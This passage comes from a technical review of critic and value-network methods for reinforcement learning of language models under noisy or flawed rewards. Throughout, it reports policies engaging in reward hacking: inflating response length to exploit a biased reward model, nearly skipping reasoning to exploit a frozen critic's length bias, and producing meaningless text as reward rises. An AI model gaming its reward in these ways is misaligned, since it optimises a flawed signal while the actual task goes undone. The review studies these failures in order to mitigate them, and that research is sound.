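VRPO raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model over seven benchmarks from 22.4% to 25.1%, while PPO lowered it to 20.6% and GRPO to 14.4%. With the stronger Qwen3-8B, VRPO reached 38.1%, and PPO ended at 34.6%, almost exactly the model's starting accuracy. However, λ-GRPO, a critic-free method that penalizes long responses, came within about one point of VRPO on both models, so much of the gain may not need a critic. With a Llama model and labels that were right only 42% of the time, every method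 lost accuracy, though VRPO lost the least.

The dialogue experiment is closer to ordinary RLHF. The policy learned to answer phone calls on a user's behalf, and its rewards came from a model trained on 36,000 labeled examples. GPT-4o evaluated the policy's conversations with a fixed scoring guide. Each score below is the average of three measures of how well the policy completed the task, handled the details and conversed.

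| Training step | PPO | GRPO | PPO with a modified reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 50 | 88.2% | 83.6% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| 100 | 81.4% | 48.1% | 81.0% | 88.1% |
| 150 | 52.4% | 39.1% | 55.5% | 85.3% |
| 200 | 48.1% | 36.3% | 49.8% | 83.8% |
| End | 40.1% | 36.2% | 47.7% | 83.8% |

PPO was level with VRPO at step 50, so the more elaborate critic had brought no benefit by then. VRPO's score fell less afterwards, though both methods finished below their starting scores. When Zhu, Dou and colleagues applied their method to the reward model instead of the critic, the final score was much lower, which supports their claim that the critic is the better place to intervene, at least on this dataset.

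The collapse came with longer responses under PPO and GRPO, while the average length under VRPO barely changed. The reward model apparently favored long responses, a repeatable flaw and therefore a harder test than random noise. Averaging cannot explain VRPO's success here, because an average over long responses includes the undeserved reward for length. VRPO's critic may instead have been slow to learn that longer responses score higher. With λ below 1, such a critic passes little of the final score back to the early tokens that lead to a long response, much as a flat critic protects against an overrated phrase. Zhu, Dou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

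### DVPO: predicting a distribution of returns

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic's single number with a distribution. The two papers share a lead author and a private dialogue dataset, so their results are not independent.

DVPO starts from the squared-error loss, whose gradient is proportional to Y − V for a prediction V and a noisy target Y. An error of 19 therefore produces a gradient 19 times as large as an error of 1. Noisy targets make the critic's updates noisy, and Zhu, Xi and colleagues say that this destabilizes PPO. Their argument does not show that training must fail, since a large batch and a small learning rate average out part of the variation.

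At each token, DVPO's critic predicts 200 quantiles of the return. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below 10% of the time. Three output heads make separate predictions, and DVPO averages them. (Other distributional critics predict a histogram and learn it by cross-entropy.) The main loss is roughly quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the pull of an outlier. Additional losses treat the two tails differently:

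- In the lower tail, DVPO penalizes the critic when its predictions are more spread out than the targets, to suppress mistaken low rewards.
- In the upper tail, it penalizes the critic when its predictions are less spread out than the targets, to preserve high rewards that the policy might learn from.
- It also penalizes an average prediction below the average target, with no matching penalty for a prediction that is too high.

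This asymmetry works against damping spurious reward spikes, because an undeserved high score falls in the upper tail, and these losses encourage the critic to represent it. DVPO also adds squared-error terms for both tails, which restore some of the strong influence of extreme values that the main loss avoids.

The distribution also affects the policy less directly than it may seem. DVPO applies GAE to each quantile and then averages the 200 results to get one advantage. GAE only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants, so this gives the same answer as averaging the quantiles first and applying ordinary GAE to the mean:

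mean of Âₜ = rₜ + γV̄(sₜ₊₁) − V̄(sₜ) + γλ · (mean of Âₜ₊₁)

Here V̄ is the mean of the predicted quantiles. A score of 20 is added in full to the last token's advantage, just as in PPO. The tail losses can help only by training the critic to predict a different mean.

### The minimum over several heads

Zhu, Xi and colleagues also tested a critic designed to reduce undeserved high values. It has several heads and uses their lowest prediction as its value estimate, an approach from robust reinforcement learning. If three heads predict 1, 1 and 15, their mean is 5.7 but their minimum is 1, so taking the minimum removes an overestimate that only some heads share. But if all three have learned that an overrated phrase leads to high scores and predict 14, 15 and 16, the minimum is still 14.

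The minimum is also too low when there is no spurious reward to filter out. If the heads' errors are independent and normally distributed, the minimum of three averages 0.85 standard deviations below the correct value. Because these low estimates enter the targets for earlier tokens, the error can build up toward the start of a response. In the DVPO experiments, the predicted values collapsed toward their lower bound. Zhu, Xi and colleagues conclude that this critic filters out upper-tail noise and trains stably, but makes the policy too pessimistic to learn from good responses.

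Their accuracy figures give a more mixed picture. These are averages over seven benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, trained on majority-vote labels.

| Training data | Before training | PPO | Minimum over heads | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6% | 37.3% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| Math | 34.6% | 34.7% | 36.0% | 39.7% |

The minimum did worse than PPO after training on science and better after training on math. In the dialogue task, the only setting with a learned reward model, the policy trained with the minimum stopped following the required response format, so Zhu, Xi and colleagues report no score. Their results don't show whether the minimum resists high outliers when the reward model is learned.

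DVPO scored 86.8% on dialogue, compared with 86.3% for the starting model, 85.2% for PPO and 28.7% for GRPO, which collapsed. Zhu, Xi and colleagues compared the models after a limited number of steps because some methods deteriorated badly with more training. DVPO gained half a percentage point over the starting model, in a comparison that ended before PPO collapsed.

On science, the quantile loss with its limit on large errors scored 36.6% without the additional losses, below PPO, and 39.6% with them. The result also depends on the settings. Doubling DVPO's risk-interval setting from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the average to 37.4%, though about two thirds of that drop came from AIME 2024, a math competition with only 30 problems.

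### VIMPO and flipped rewards

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, keep the idea of learning through a value function but train no separate critic. They derive the value from the policy, using how much more likely the policy makes each token than the reference does. For a response with reward R from a group with average reward R̄, the value loss is

½ [ Σₜ ( β log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ) − β KLₜ ) − (R − R̄) ]²

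KLₜ is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions at token t. The loss pushes the policy to raise the total log-probability of responses that scored above the group average and lower it for the rest. Each token's bracketed term, before the reward is subtracted, also serves as its advantage in a PPO-style update. The reward therefore appears only in the target of the value loss, not directly in the advantage. Kang and colleagues suggest that this separation makes the policy less sensitive to wrong rewards.

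The separation is weaker than in ordinary PPO, because the value loss updates the policy's own weights. When training starts, the policy and the reference are identical and the sum is zero. The gradient-descent step is then

β (R − R̄) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

This is an ordinary policy-gradient step with the group average as the baseline, scaled by β. If one response scores 20 and the other seven score 1, R − R̄ is 16.6 for the first, as in GRPO without division by the standard deviation. In principle, the updates stop raising that response's probability once β times the rise in its total log-probability reaches 16.6. With the β of 0.0005 that Kang and colleagues used, the rise would have to exceed 33,000, which is impossible for any ordinary response.

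To test robustness, Kang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math and flipped each right-or-wrong reward with a probability of 25%. After 200 steps, VIMPO averaged 35.9% across four benchmarks, compared with 32.2% for GRPO. VIMPO led on all four, with the largest gap on AIME 2024 (18.3% against 13.0%). They ran each method only once. They also did not compare against PPO, so the experiment cannot show how a separately trained critic would have performed.

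Random flips are also the kind of noise that averaging handles best. If the trainer flips a reward r of 0 or 1 with probability q, its expected value becomes

(1 − q)r + q(1 − r) = q + (1 − 2q)r

For q = 0.25, the expected reward is 0.25 + 0.5r. Correct answers get 0.75 on average and wrong ones get 0.25, so the gap is half as large but the ranking is unchanged. With enough responses, the average recovers the right ranking. Averaging cannot correct a repeatable flaw, because the flaw changes the expected reward.

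A method can also survive symmetric noise without a value function. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) added normally distributed noise to the rewards of one such method. As the noise's standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 1.0, a small FlanT5 model's win rate, judged by GPT-4o, fell gradually from 83.9% to 77.2%.

### A frozen critic in place of the reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) take the idea to its extreme in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a critic on about 563,000 math responses, using rewards from an automatic answer checker, and then froze it. After that, the critic's prediction at the end of a response replaced the checker's reward, so no individual score from the checker could reach the policy. The policy learned only from what the critic had generalized from earlier responses.

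This reward failed when used without correction. Within 100 steps, responses became 73% shorter and accuracy on the validation problems fell by 17 points. By step 230, accuracy had fallen by 32 points. The critic had learned to give longer responses lower values, even when two responses to the same problem were both right or both wrong. The checker did not penalize length, but longer responses in the training data were more often wrong, and the critic had turned this correlation into a systematic error. The policy then exploited this error by hardly reasoning.

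The version that worked subtracts an estimate of the length bias, then uses a threshold to convert the result to 0 or 1. It averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the real checker and 40.0% before this stage of training. When Li, Li and colleagues kept the length correction but removed the threshold, accuracy on AIME 2026 peaked at 29.2%, above PPO's best of 25.0%, and then fell to 16.2%. Even with the threshold, the share of responses the critic rewarded rose to about 5 percentage points above the share that were correct.

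PPO with λ below 1 also lets the critic's predictions guide the policy, but new rewards keep correcting the critic, so a bias like this one should have less time to grow. The new rewards correct only errors that originate in the critic, because when the reward model itself overrates a phrase, each new score reinforces the critic's overestimate.

### Large, one-sided errors

None of these experiments directly tests whether a critic absorbs spikes, which would require adding rare, very high scores to the rewards. Flipped and majority-vote rewards cannot exceed the reward for a correct answer. The frozen critic had a one-sided bias, but most of its predictions lay between 0 and 1. The dialogue experiments come closest, because a learned reward model apparently overrated long responses. However, the VRPO and DVPO papers report how often its scores were wrong, but not by how much. A mild bias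 toward long responses that affects thousands of scores could cause the collapse in the table above without any extreme scores.

Zhu, Xi and colleagues themselves limit their claim for DVPO to moderate noise, and acknowledge that extreme reward corruption can still degrade performance.

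## The view that the value network adds noise of its own

A critic can filter out bad rewards only if its predictions are good, and it is still learning while the policy depends on it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning for language models, points out that the critic has its own loss and instabilities. Any drift in its predictions carries over into the advantages.

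Direct checks of PPO critics have often found them inaccurate. *VinePPO* (2024) estimated the true value of each step in a solution by having the policy complete the solution from that step 256 times and averaging the results. The critic often mistook hopeless positions for good ones and vice versa. Its accuracy at telling them apart started low and rose to 65%. For most of training, it ranked possible next steps little better than chance.

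*Hista and Numca* (2026) compares a critic's predictions with the group averages that GRPO uses. The critic's predictions were scattered widely around those averages on problems it had not trained on, mostly because of estimation error. After it trained on the problems, its predictions added little to the group average, which GRPO gets without a second network. The flat critics that Li, Yan and colleagues trained could still distinguish between responses.

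### When a critic makes advantages noisier

Pan and colleagues work out how bad a critic has to be before a plain average is better. They split each return into two parts:

G = V(s) + ε

V(s) is the true value of the state under the current policy, and ε is the luck of which tokens the policy samples afterwards. The critic predicts V(s) + δ(s), where δ is its error. Three variances then matter:

- R is the average variance of ε, the sampling noise. (In this formula R is a variance, not a reward.)
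- P_A is the variance of δ, the critic's error.
- P_B is the variance of V(s), or how much the true values differ across the states in the batch.

At λ = 1 the advantage is the return minus the prediction, which leaves ε − δ. If the critic's error is independent of the sampling noise, the variance of the advantage is R + P_A. Subtracting the batch average instead leaves the differences between states in place, so the variance is R + P_B, the same as the variance of the returns. Putting both into the definition of explained variance gives

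EV = 1 − (R + P_A) / (R + P_B) = (P_B − P_A) / (P_B + R)

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether P_B or P_A is larger. When the sign is negative, the critic's errors vary more than the values it is supposed to track, and the advantages would be less noisy without the critic.

Suppose the policy solves half the problems 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success. Then P_B is 0.09 and R is 0.16. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, its explained variance is 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the explained variance is −0.28. Even a perfect critic only reaches 0.36, because it cannot predict the chance variation between attempts at the same problem, so a low positive explained variance does not prove that a critic is bad.

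The result also depends on which responses the trainer pools. If they come from many prompts, a critic can do well just by predicting which prompts are hard. Responses to a single prompt all start from the same state, so P_B is zero before the first token and the critic can beat the average only on differences that emerge later.

### Sokoban and FrozenLake

Pan and colleagues used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. The reward was 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 for an unsolved one, with a small penalty for badly formatted output. For roughly the first 150 of 500 steps, the critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero, the policy's gradients were unusually large, and its success rate was low and erratic. This fits the theory that the critic adds noise, but it doesn't show that the critic caused these problems,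 since a policy that has barely started learning will do badly anyway.

Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment on FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in which a chosen move works only a third of the time. After 200 steps of PPO, when the policy had converged, they added random noise to every prediction the critic made and trained for another 150 steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, while the average size of the predicted values was about 0.5. Success fell steadily as the noise grew, and collapsed at a standard deviation of 10.

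So a bad enough critic can ruin a policy that has already learned its task. The experiment is less informative about the boundary at zero explained variance. Rewards between −0.1 and 1 have a variance of at most about 0.3, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 already pushes explained variance below −2, and a standard deviation of 10 pushes it below −300. PPO seems to tolerate a critic with explained variance well below zero before it breaks down completely.

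Two remedies made training faster and steadier on both tasks. One used the batch average as the baseline for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake, while the critic trained. The other trained the critic alone for 200 steps before the first policy update, which is a large addition here because the main FrozenLake runs lasted only 200 steps. Using the batch average adds almost no computation, and it helped on Sokoban even though it covered only a third of the period in which explained variance was low.

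### Switching the critic off

Ideally, a trainer would blend the two baselines. Pan and colleagues take the weights from the Kalman filter, a standard way to combine two noisy estimates, which gives the average a weight of P_A / (P_A + P_B). Nobody can compute this weight during training because it depends on the true values. But the sign of explained variance shows which baseline should get more weight, so their algorithm, EVPO, measures explained variance over each prompt's group of responses. If it is positive, EVPO uses the critic's predictions as the baseline. Otherwise, it uses the group's average return.

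The table gives success rates on four tasks. StarPO-S is a variant of PPO that drops the responses whose rewards vary least, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO that replaces groups whose rewards are all the same.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| StarPO-S | 45.5% | 35.9% | 17.8% | 37.1% |
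| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 38.5% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

This is a weak case against critics in general. PPO beat GRPO by 11 to 38 points on the three interactive tasks and lost on MATH by 0.6 points, or three answers out of 512. The stronger claim is that a useful critic can still do harm before it is well trained, and EVPO's 29-point lead over PPO on Sokoban supports that. The MATH result is weaker evidence because each figure is a method's best score during training on only 32 validation problems, so a lead of three or four points could easily be chance.

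Pan and colleagues also varied the threshold from −0.2 to 0.2. Zero worked best on both tasks they tried. With a higher threshold, the policy improved normally and then collapsed, apparently because it needed the critic later in training. With a lower one, the undertrained critic slowed early progress. On most tasks, the trainer used the group average less often as training went on. The exception was FrozenLake, where the trend reversed around step 80, when the policy stopped improving.

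### A spike and the measured explained variance

The theorem concerns the true variances, but the trainer has to estimate them from a few returns, and Pan and colleagues give no bound on the resulting error. They also list learned reward models among the settings where explained variance may behave differently. This could happen, for example, when a single score is spurious.

Suppose ordinary scores average 1, with P_B = 0.6 and R = 0.4, and the critic's errors have a variance of P_A = 0.1. Explained variance is then 0.5. Now the reward model gives one response 20, where the critic predicted 1. Nothing in the text foretold the extra 19 points, so they count as sampling noise and inflate R. Since R appears only in the denominator of the formula, the measured value shrinks to

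EV′ = EV / (1 + Δ² / (Nσ²))

Here Δ is the size of the spike (19), N is the number of responses, and σ² is the variance of the ordinary scores (1).

| Responses | R | Measured explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| No spike | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| One spike in a batch of 512 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| One spike in a group of 16 | 23 | 0.02 |

The critic is equally good in all three rows, but a practitioner looking at the group of 16 would conclude that it had learned almost nothing.

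In this example, the measured value for the group of 16 stays positive only because the critic's prediction for the spiked response was exactly average. If that prediction had been at least 0.21 below the average of the others, the measured value would be negative and EVPO would discard the critic. If the critic's errors are unrelated to the true values, its predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so this would happen in roughly 40% of such groups. In the batch of 512, the prediction would have to be at least 5.8 below that average, which is very unlikely.

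Discarding the critic is a mistake here. The spike raises the group average to about 2.2, so each of the fifteen ordinary responses loses 1.2 points of advantage, while the spike's own advantage is still 17.8, down from 19. The critic's predictions were made before the spike, so the spike doesn't change them. EVPO may therefore give up the steadier baseline in the very groups that need it.

A repeatable flaw has the opposite effect. If a tenth of responses contain a phrase that earns 19 undeserved points, and the critic has learned to predict the bonus once the phrase has appeared, explained variance measured after that point rises to about 0.99. EVPO would then rely fully on the critic, because explained variance measures how well the critic predicts the scores, whether or not the responses deserve them.

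Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that explained variance can also be misleading because of how it is computed. Many trainers build the critic's targets partly from its own earlier predictions, which the critic can easily match. On math problems with rewards of 0 or 1, explained variance against such targets quickly approached one while training remained unstable. It was informative when measured against the actual rewards, so anyone using it as a switch needs to compute it that way.

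### Flipped signs in LightningRL

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, report one of the larger drops in accuracy from adding a value model. They train a diffusion language model, which fills in several tokens at a time within blocks of 32, instead of writing one token after another. They reward both correct answers and speed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model scored 90.3% without a value model and 80.7% with one. It was also slightly slower with the value model, at 5.14 tokens per step against 5.58. The model had scored 88.9% before this training, so training with a value model left it less accurate than before.

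Hu and colleagues conjecture that the critic's errors often flip the sign of the advantage. If a state's true value is 0.7 and the response earns a reward of 1, the advantage should be 0.3. A critic that predicts 1.2 makes it −0.2 instead, so training discourages a good step. They expect this to be common in their setting because one step can change many tokens at once, and the value may jump in ways that are hard for a critic to learn.

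This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often signs flipped. It describes the errors as accumulating along the response, yet training used λ = 1, so only the value error at the current step enters the advantage estimate, and it adds noise but not bias. The training recipe is also fragile in ways unrelated to the value model. Removing an auxiliary loss on correct answers, with no value model involved, lowered accuracy to the same 80.7%. The result may not carry over to ordinary language models, which generate one token per step.

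If sign flips matter, they matter more for ordinary responses than for spikes. An error of 0.5 can easily flip the sign of an advantage of 0.3 but barely changes an advantage of 19. A noisy critic would therefore obscure real differences between responses but leave the spurious spike prominent.

All of this assumes λ = 1. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) instead sets λ to 0, so the signal comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions. The paper acknowledges that this requires an accurate critic.

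### Critics that see the answer

If P_A is too large, one option is to make the critic's task easier. The trainer discards the critic after training, so the critic can use information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, call such a critic a privileged value function and try three kinds of extra information: the correct answer, the complete solution to a Sudoku, and the other responses to the same prompt with their rewards.

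The baseline still cancels on average at λ = 1, by the same argument as for an ordinary critic, if the extra information does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose, given the text so far. A reference answer meets this condition, but the rest of the response and its reward do not. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning in general, that any signal that depends on the state of the environment leaves the policy gradient unbiased.

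Venkatraman and colleagues compared privileged critics with ordinary ones on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in four experiments with two or three runs each. The privileged critic explained more of the variance in returns and led to higher training rewards every time. The improvement was largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic almost has to solve the puzzle before it can tell whether a partly filled grid is still correct. On CodeIO, which involves predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average and the privileged one did better than both. In the experiments that included a group-average run, the runs with critics used two more eight-GPU machines than that run did.

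A critic with higher explained variance does not always produce a better policy. In Qi and colleagues' small-scale test, showing the critic the answer raised explained variance and sped up training. But accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting to the 1,460 training problems. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) gives its critic more detailed help in the form of two reference attempts that agree up to a certain step and then diverge.

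Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a gentler alternative to EVPO's switch. TETHER mixes the two baselines:

b = (1 − ρ)B + ρV

B is the average reward of the other responses in the group, V is the critic's prediction, and ρ is the weight on the critic. Training starts with ρ = 0. After each batch, the trainer finds the weight that would have best predicted the returns and moves ρ 5% of the way towards it. The new ρ applies only from the next batch on, so no response's reward affects its own baseline through ρ. EVPO lacks this safeguard because it chooses each group's baseline using that group's own returns.

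The mixture beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on Reasoning Gym (a mix of short reasoning puzzles) and formal theorem proving, tied with it on CodeIO and lost to it on Sudoku. Unlike EVPO's switch, the mixture also responds when a critic is wrong by the same amount everywhere, because it uses squared errors, which include a constant offset. A critic that predicts half a point too high after a one-off spike would therefore lose some of its weight.

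TETHER should also handle the spike better. If one response in a group of eight scores 20 and the others score 1, and the critic predicts 1 for all of them, then for each ordinary response the average of the other seven scores is 3.7, while the critic is exactly right. For the spiked response, both baselines are 1 and equally wrong. The best-fitting ρ for this group is 1, so the spike shifts weight towards the critic, whereas EVPO's measurement would gradually move towards dropping the critic. But the shift only helps later batches, and by then the critic may have trained on the spike.

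Privileged information helps less when the reward model is flawed. A reference answer may help the critic estimate how good a response is, but the critic still trains on the flawed scores. A critic that is given the other responses' rewards will also be given any spurious 20 among them. Venkatraman and colleagues did not face either problem, because all their rewards were 0 or 1. They trained the critic as a classifier that outputs a probability of success, so it could not have predicted a 20 even if one had appeared.

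## The view that rewards should be bounded before the value network sees them

No critic can fully correct for a spurious reward of 20. If it predicts 1, the last token still gets an advantage of 19, and if it learns to predict 20, it may overestimate good responses that resemble this one. If the trainer first squeezes the scores into a fixed range, the 20 never reaches the critic or the policy.

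*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, first posted in February 2025, argues that the reward should be bounded, because very large scores can stop reflecting quality and make the critic's task harder. It also argues that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. The paper finds that low scores are relatively safe to optimize, while at high scores the policy is more likely to exploit flaws.

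Its proposed reward, Preference as Reward (PAR), follows both principles:

r_PAR = (1/M) Σₘ σ( r − r_refᵐ )

Here r is the score of the policy's response, and r_refᵐ is the score of the m-th of M responses that the frozen reference model wrote to the same prompt. The reward model was trained on human comparisons using the same sigmoid σ, so each term is the model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to that reference response.

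The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the difference r − r_ref starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Applying the sigmoid without subtracting a reference score worked much worse.

### A score of 20 after the sigmoid

Suppose the only reference response scores 1. An ordinary response that also scores 1 then gets a shaped reward of 0.5. The table gives the advantages at λ = 1 for a critic that predicts 1 before shaping and 0.5 after.

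| Score | Advantage without shaping | Reward after the sigmoid | Advantage after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.482 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.498 |
| 20 | 19 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Without shaping, the spike's advantage is 9.5 times that of a good response that scores 3. After the sigmoid, it is only 1.3 times as large, and a spike with a score of 2,000 would not change that ratio.

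Whitening removes only part of the benefit. If ordinary scores are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 1.7, their rewards after the sigmoid have a standard deviation of about 0.29. The spike's whitened advantage is then about 1.7, compared with about 10 without the sigmoid. But if the other 511 responses all have the same score, the spike's whitened advantage is 22.6 even with the sigmoid.

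The reference scores come from the same flawed reward model, so they can spike too. If the only reference response gets a spurious 20, every ordinary response to that prompt gets a reward close to zero, and the policy learns almost nothing about which one is better. If nine of ten references score 1 and the other scores 20, a response that scores 1 gets a reward of 0.45 and a response that scores 3 gets 0.79. The paper found that one reference worked about as well as ten on average, but a trainer worried about spikes has a reason to use several.

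### Return variance and the critic's loss

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* hypothesizes that large scores destabilize PPO by adding variance to the returns. This would make the critic less accurate, which would lead to excessive advantages and overly aggressive policy steps.

The paper's theorem covers only the link between large scores and return variance. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, and γ is below 1, then

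Var(Gₜ) ≤ 1 / (1 − γ)²

If each reward is at most 1 in absolute value, their discounted sum is at most 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value. The variance of that sum is therefore also bounded, because a quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4.

This limit is too loose to show that bounding helps. At the paper's γ of 0.999 it is a million, while the unshaped scores in the example, 511 ones and a 20, have a variance of 0.70. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, there is no limit. If the KL penalties are negligible, a tighter limit of 0.25 applies, because that is the largest variance a single final reward between 0 and 1 can have. In the example, the sigmoid lowers the variance from 0.70 to about 0.0005.

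The paper also shows that the critic's loss is lower and steadier with PAR, but this is partly because the sigmoid shrinks the scale of the rewards. The sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so for a fixed reference score it cuts the variance of the scores by a factor of at least 16. A critic that explained the same share of the variance as before would have a loss at least 16 times smaller without being any better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports that response length, KL divergence and perplexity (how improbable the policy finds the text) were better signs of stable training than the reward or the losses.

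The more meaningful change is that the ratio of the spike's error to the typical spread of scores falls from about 11 before shaping to 1.7 afterwards, so the critic's update depends much less on that one response.

### PPO with different reward limits

The paper's first experiments used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, for one pass over about 33,000 prompts from a general instruction dataset. The reward model agreed with the dataset's preferences about 70% of the time. After training, DeepSeek-V3 compared the model's responses with those of the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and scored the trained model's responses out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations.

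| Reward used for PPO | Limits | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | – | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Raw score | none | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | none | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | moving | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| Logarithm of a centered sigmoid | upper only | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.9 |
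| PAR | 0 and 1 | 70.8% | 5.1 |

With raw scores, the reward kept rising while the responses became nearly worthless. One policy, when asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, wrote technical-sounding phrases that meant nothing.

Clipping failed completely even though it limits every score. With a running mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.7, it would cut a spike of 20 to 2.7, which protects well against a one-off error. But as the policy learns to exploit a flaw and its average score rises, the clipping limit rises too. PAR compares scores with those of a frozen model, so its scale stays fixed. The failures in the table therefore seem to come from the policy gradually learning to exploit repeatable flaws rather than from rare spikes.

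The moving ceiling cannot be the whole explanation, because rescaling by the running minimum and maximum also has moving bounds and did well for one pass, though its win rate fell in a second pass while PAR's held up. This rescaling and PAR both shrink the differences between ordinary responses, whereas clipping leaves most of them at full size. All methods used the same KL coefficient, so the penalty for leaving the reference weighed more heavily against the shrunken rewards. A stronger penalty also helped in the paper's tests with raw scores, where raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but improved the win rate. Some of PAR's gain may therefore come from a stronger effective KL penalty and have little to do with the critic.

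### Collapses with and without a critic

A second set of experiments gives better evidence about the critic. It compared raw scores with PAR on a dataset of helpful dialogue, using four base models and several algorithms. Training failed in two ways. One was reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the win rate falls because the policy optimizes a bad objective. The other was collapse, in which the reward itself falls because the policy fails to optimize even that objective.

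With raw scores, PPO on Gemma2-9B went through a period of reward hacking and then collapsed after about 2,600 steps, and its win rate fell to zero. Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed. PAR kept both stable, with Llama's win rate above 60%. On Qwen3-4B, neither reward caused problems. A2C, a simpler method that also has a critic, collapsed on both Gemma models with raw scores. On Gemma2-2B, its reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 and then dropped to 1.7, and the win rate ended at 40%, compared with about 74% with PAR.

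GRPO, which has no critic, did not collapse on any of the four models, though reward hacking still occurred. On Llama, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than PAR, with 84% against 81%.

This pattern suggests that unbounded scores do additional harm through the critic. For Gemma2-9B, PPO and GRPO even used the same policy learning rate. However, GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so with the paper's groups of five, no advantage can exceed 2. Switching from PPO to GRPO therefore both removes the critic and limits the advantages. Bounding errors only inside the critic's loss would help separate the two effects.

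These win rates come from GPT-5-nano's judgments. Two human annotators agreed with it on about 75% of 200 comparisons, so small differences between methods mean little, but a fall to zero is hard to attribute to judging error.

### Limits on the policy step

Bounded rewards may still be necessary even though PPO has several safeguards against large updates, because the usual safeguards do little about a large advantage. Zheng and colleagues, however, compared many ways of implementing PPO for language models and identified constraints on the policy as the key to stable training.

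The table gives the factor that multiplies the token's log-probability gradient under ratio clipping with ε = 0.2, for advantages of 19 and −19.

| Ratio | Advantage 19 | Advantage −19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 19 | −19 |
| 1.1 | 20.9 | −20.9 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −28.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −57 |

Clipping has no effect on the first step, when the ratio is 1. That step can move the ratio well past 1.2, and clipping then removes later gradients but does not undo the step.

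The factor never exceeds 1.2 × 19 = 22.8 for the positive advantage, but it has no limit for the negative one. PPO takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped objectives, and the unclipped one is lower when a token with a negative advantage has become more likely. This lets PPO correct an unwanted rise in the token's probability, but the correction can be very large.

A spike can create this situation indirectly. The first update on a spiked response may also make its common words more likely in other responses. If whitening or an inflated critic has given those words negative advantages there, the next pass over the batch pushes them down more strongly than the advantage alone would.

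Gradient clipping scales down the whole batch's gradient when its length exceeds a set limit. Suppose the spike contributes a gradient of length 19 and the other responses together contribute a perpendicular one of length 1. With a limit of 5, clipping shrinks the spike's part to 4.99 and the rest to 0.26. The step is shorter, but it still points almost entirely in the spike's direction, and the policy learns less from the other responses. Whitening has a similar weakness.

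*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) measured these effects on eight simulated robot tasks. The gradients on the first step after sampling became more heavy-tailed as training went on. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the heavy tails, so the advantages were the source. PPO's clipping reduced the extra outliers that arose on later steps over the same data, but not the outliers in the advantages.

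Most of those outlier advantages were negative, which suggests that the critic had overestimated returns. A spurious reward spike starts with a positive outlier, so the robot results do not apply directly to reward spikes. Still, limiting the negative advantages improved performance on five of the eight tasks, with the limit tuned separately for each task.

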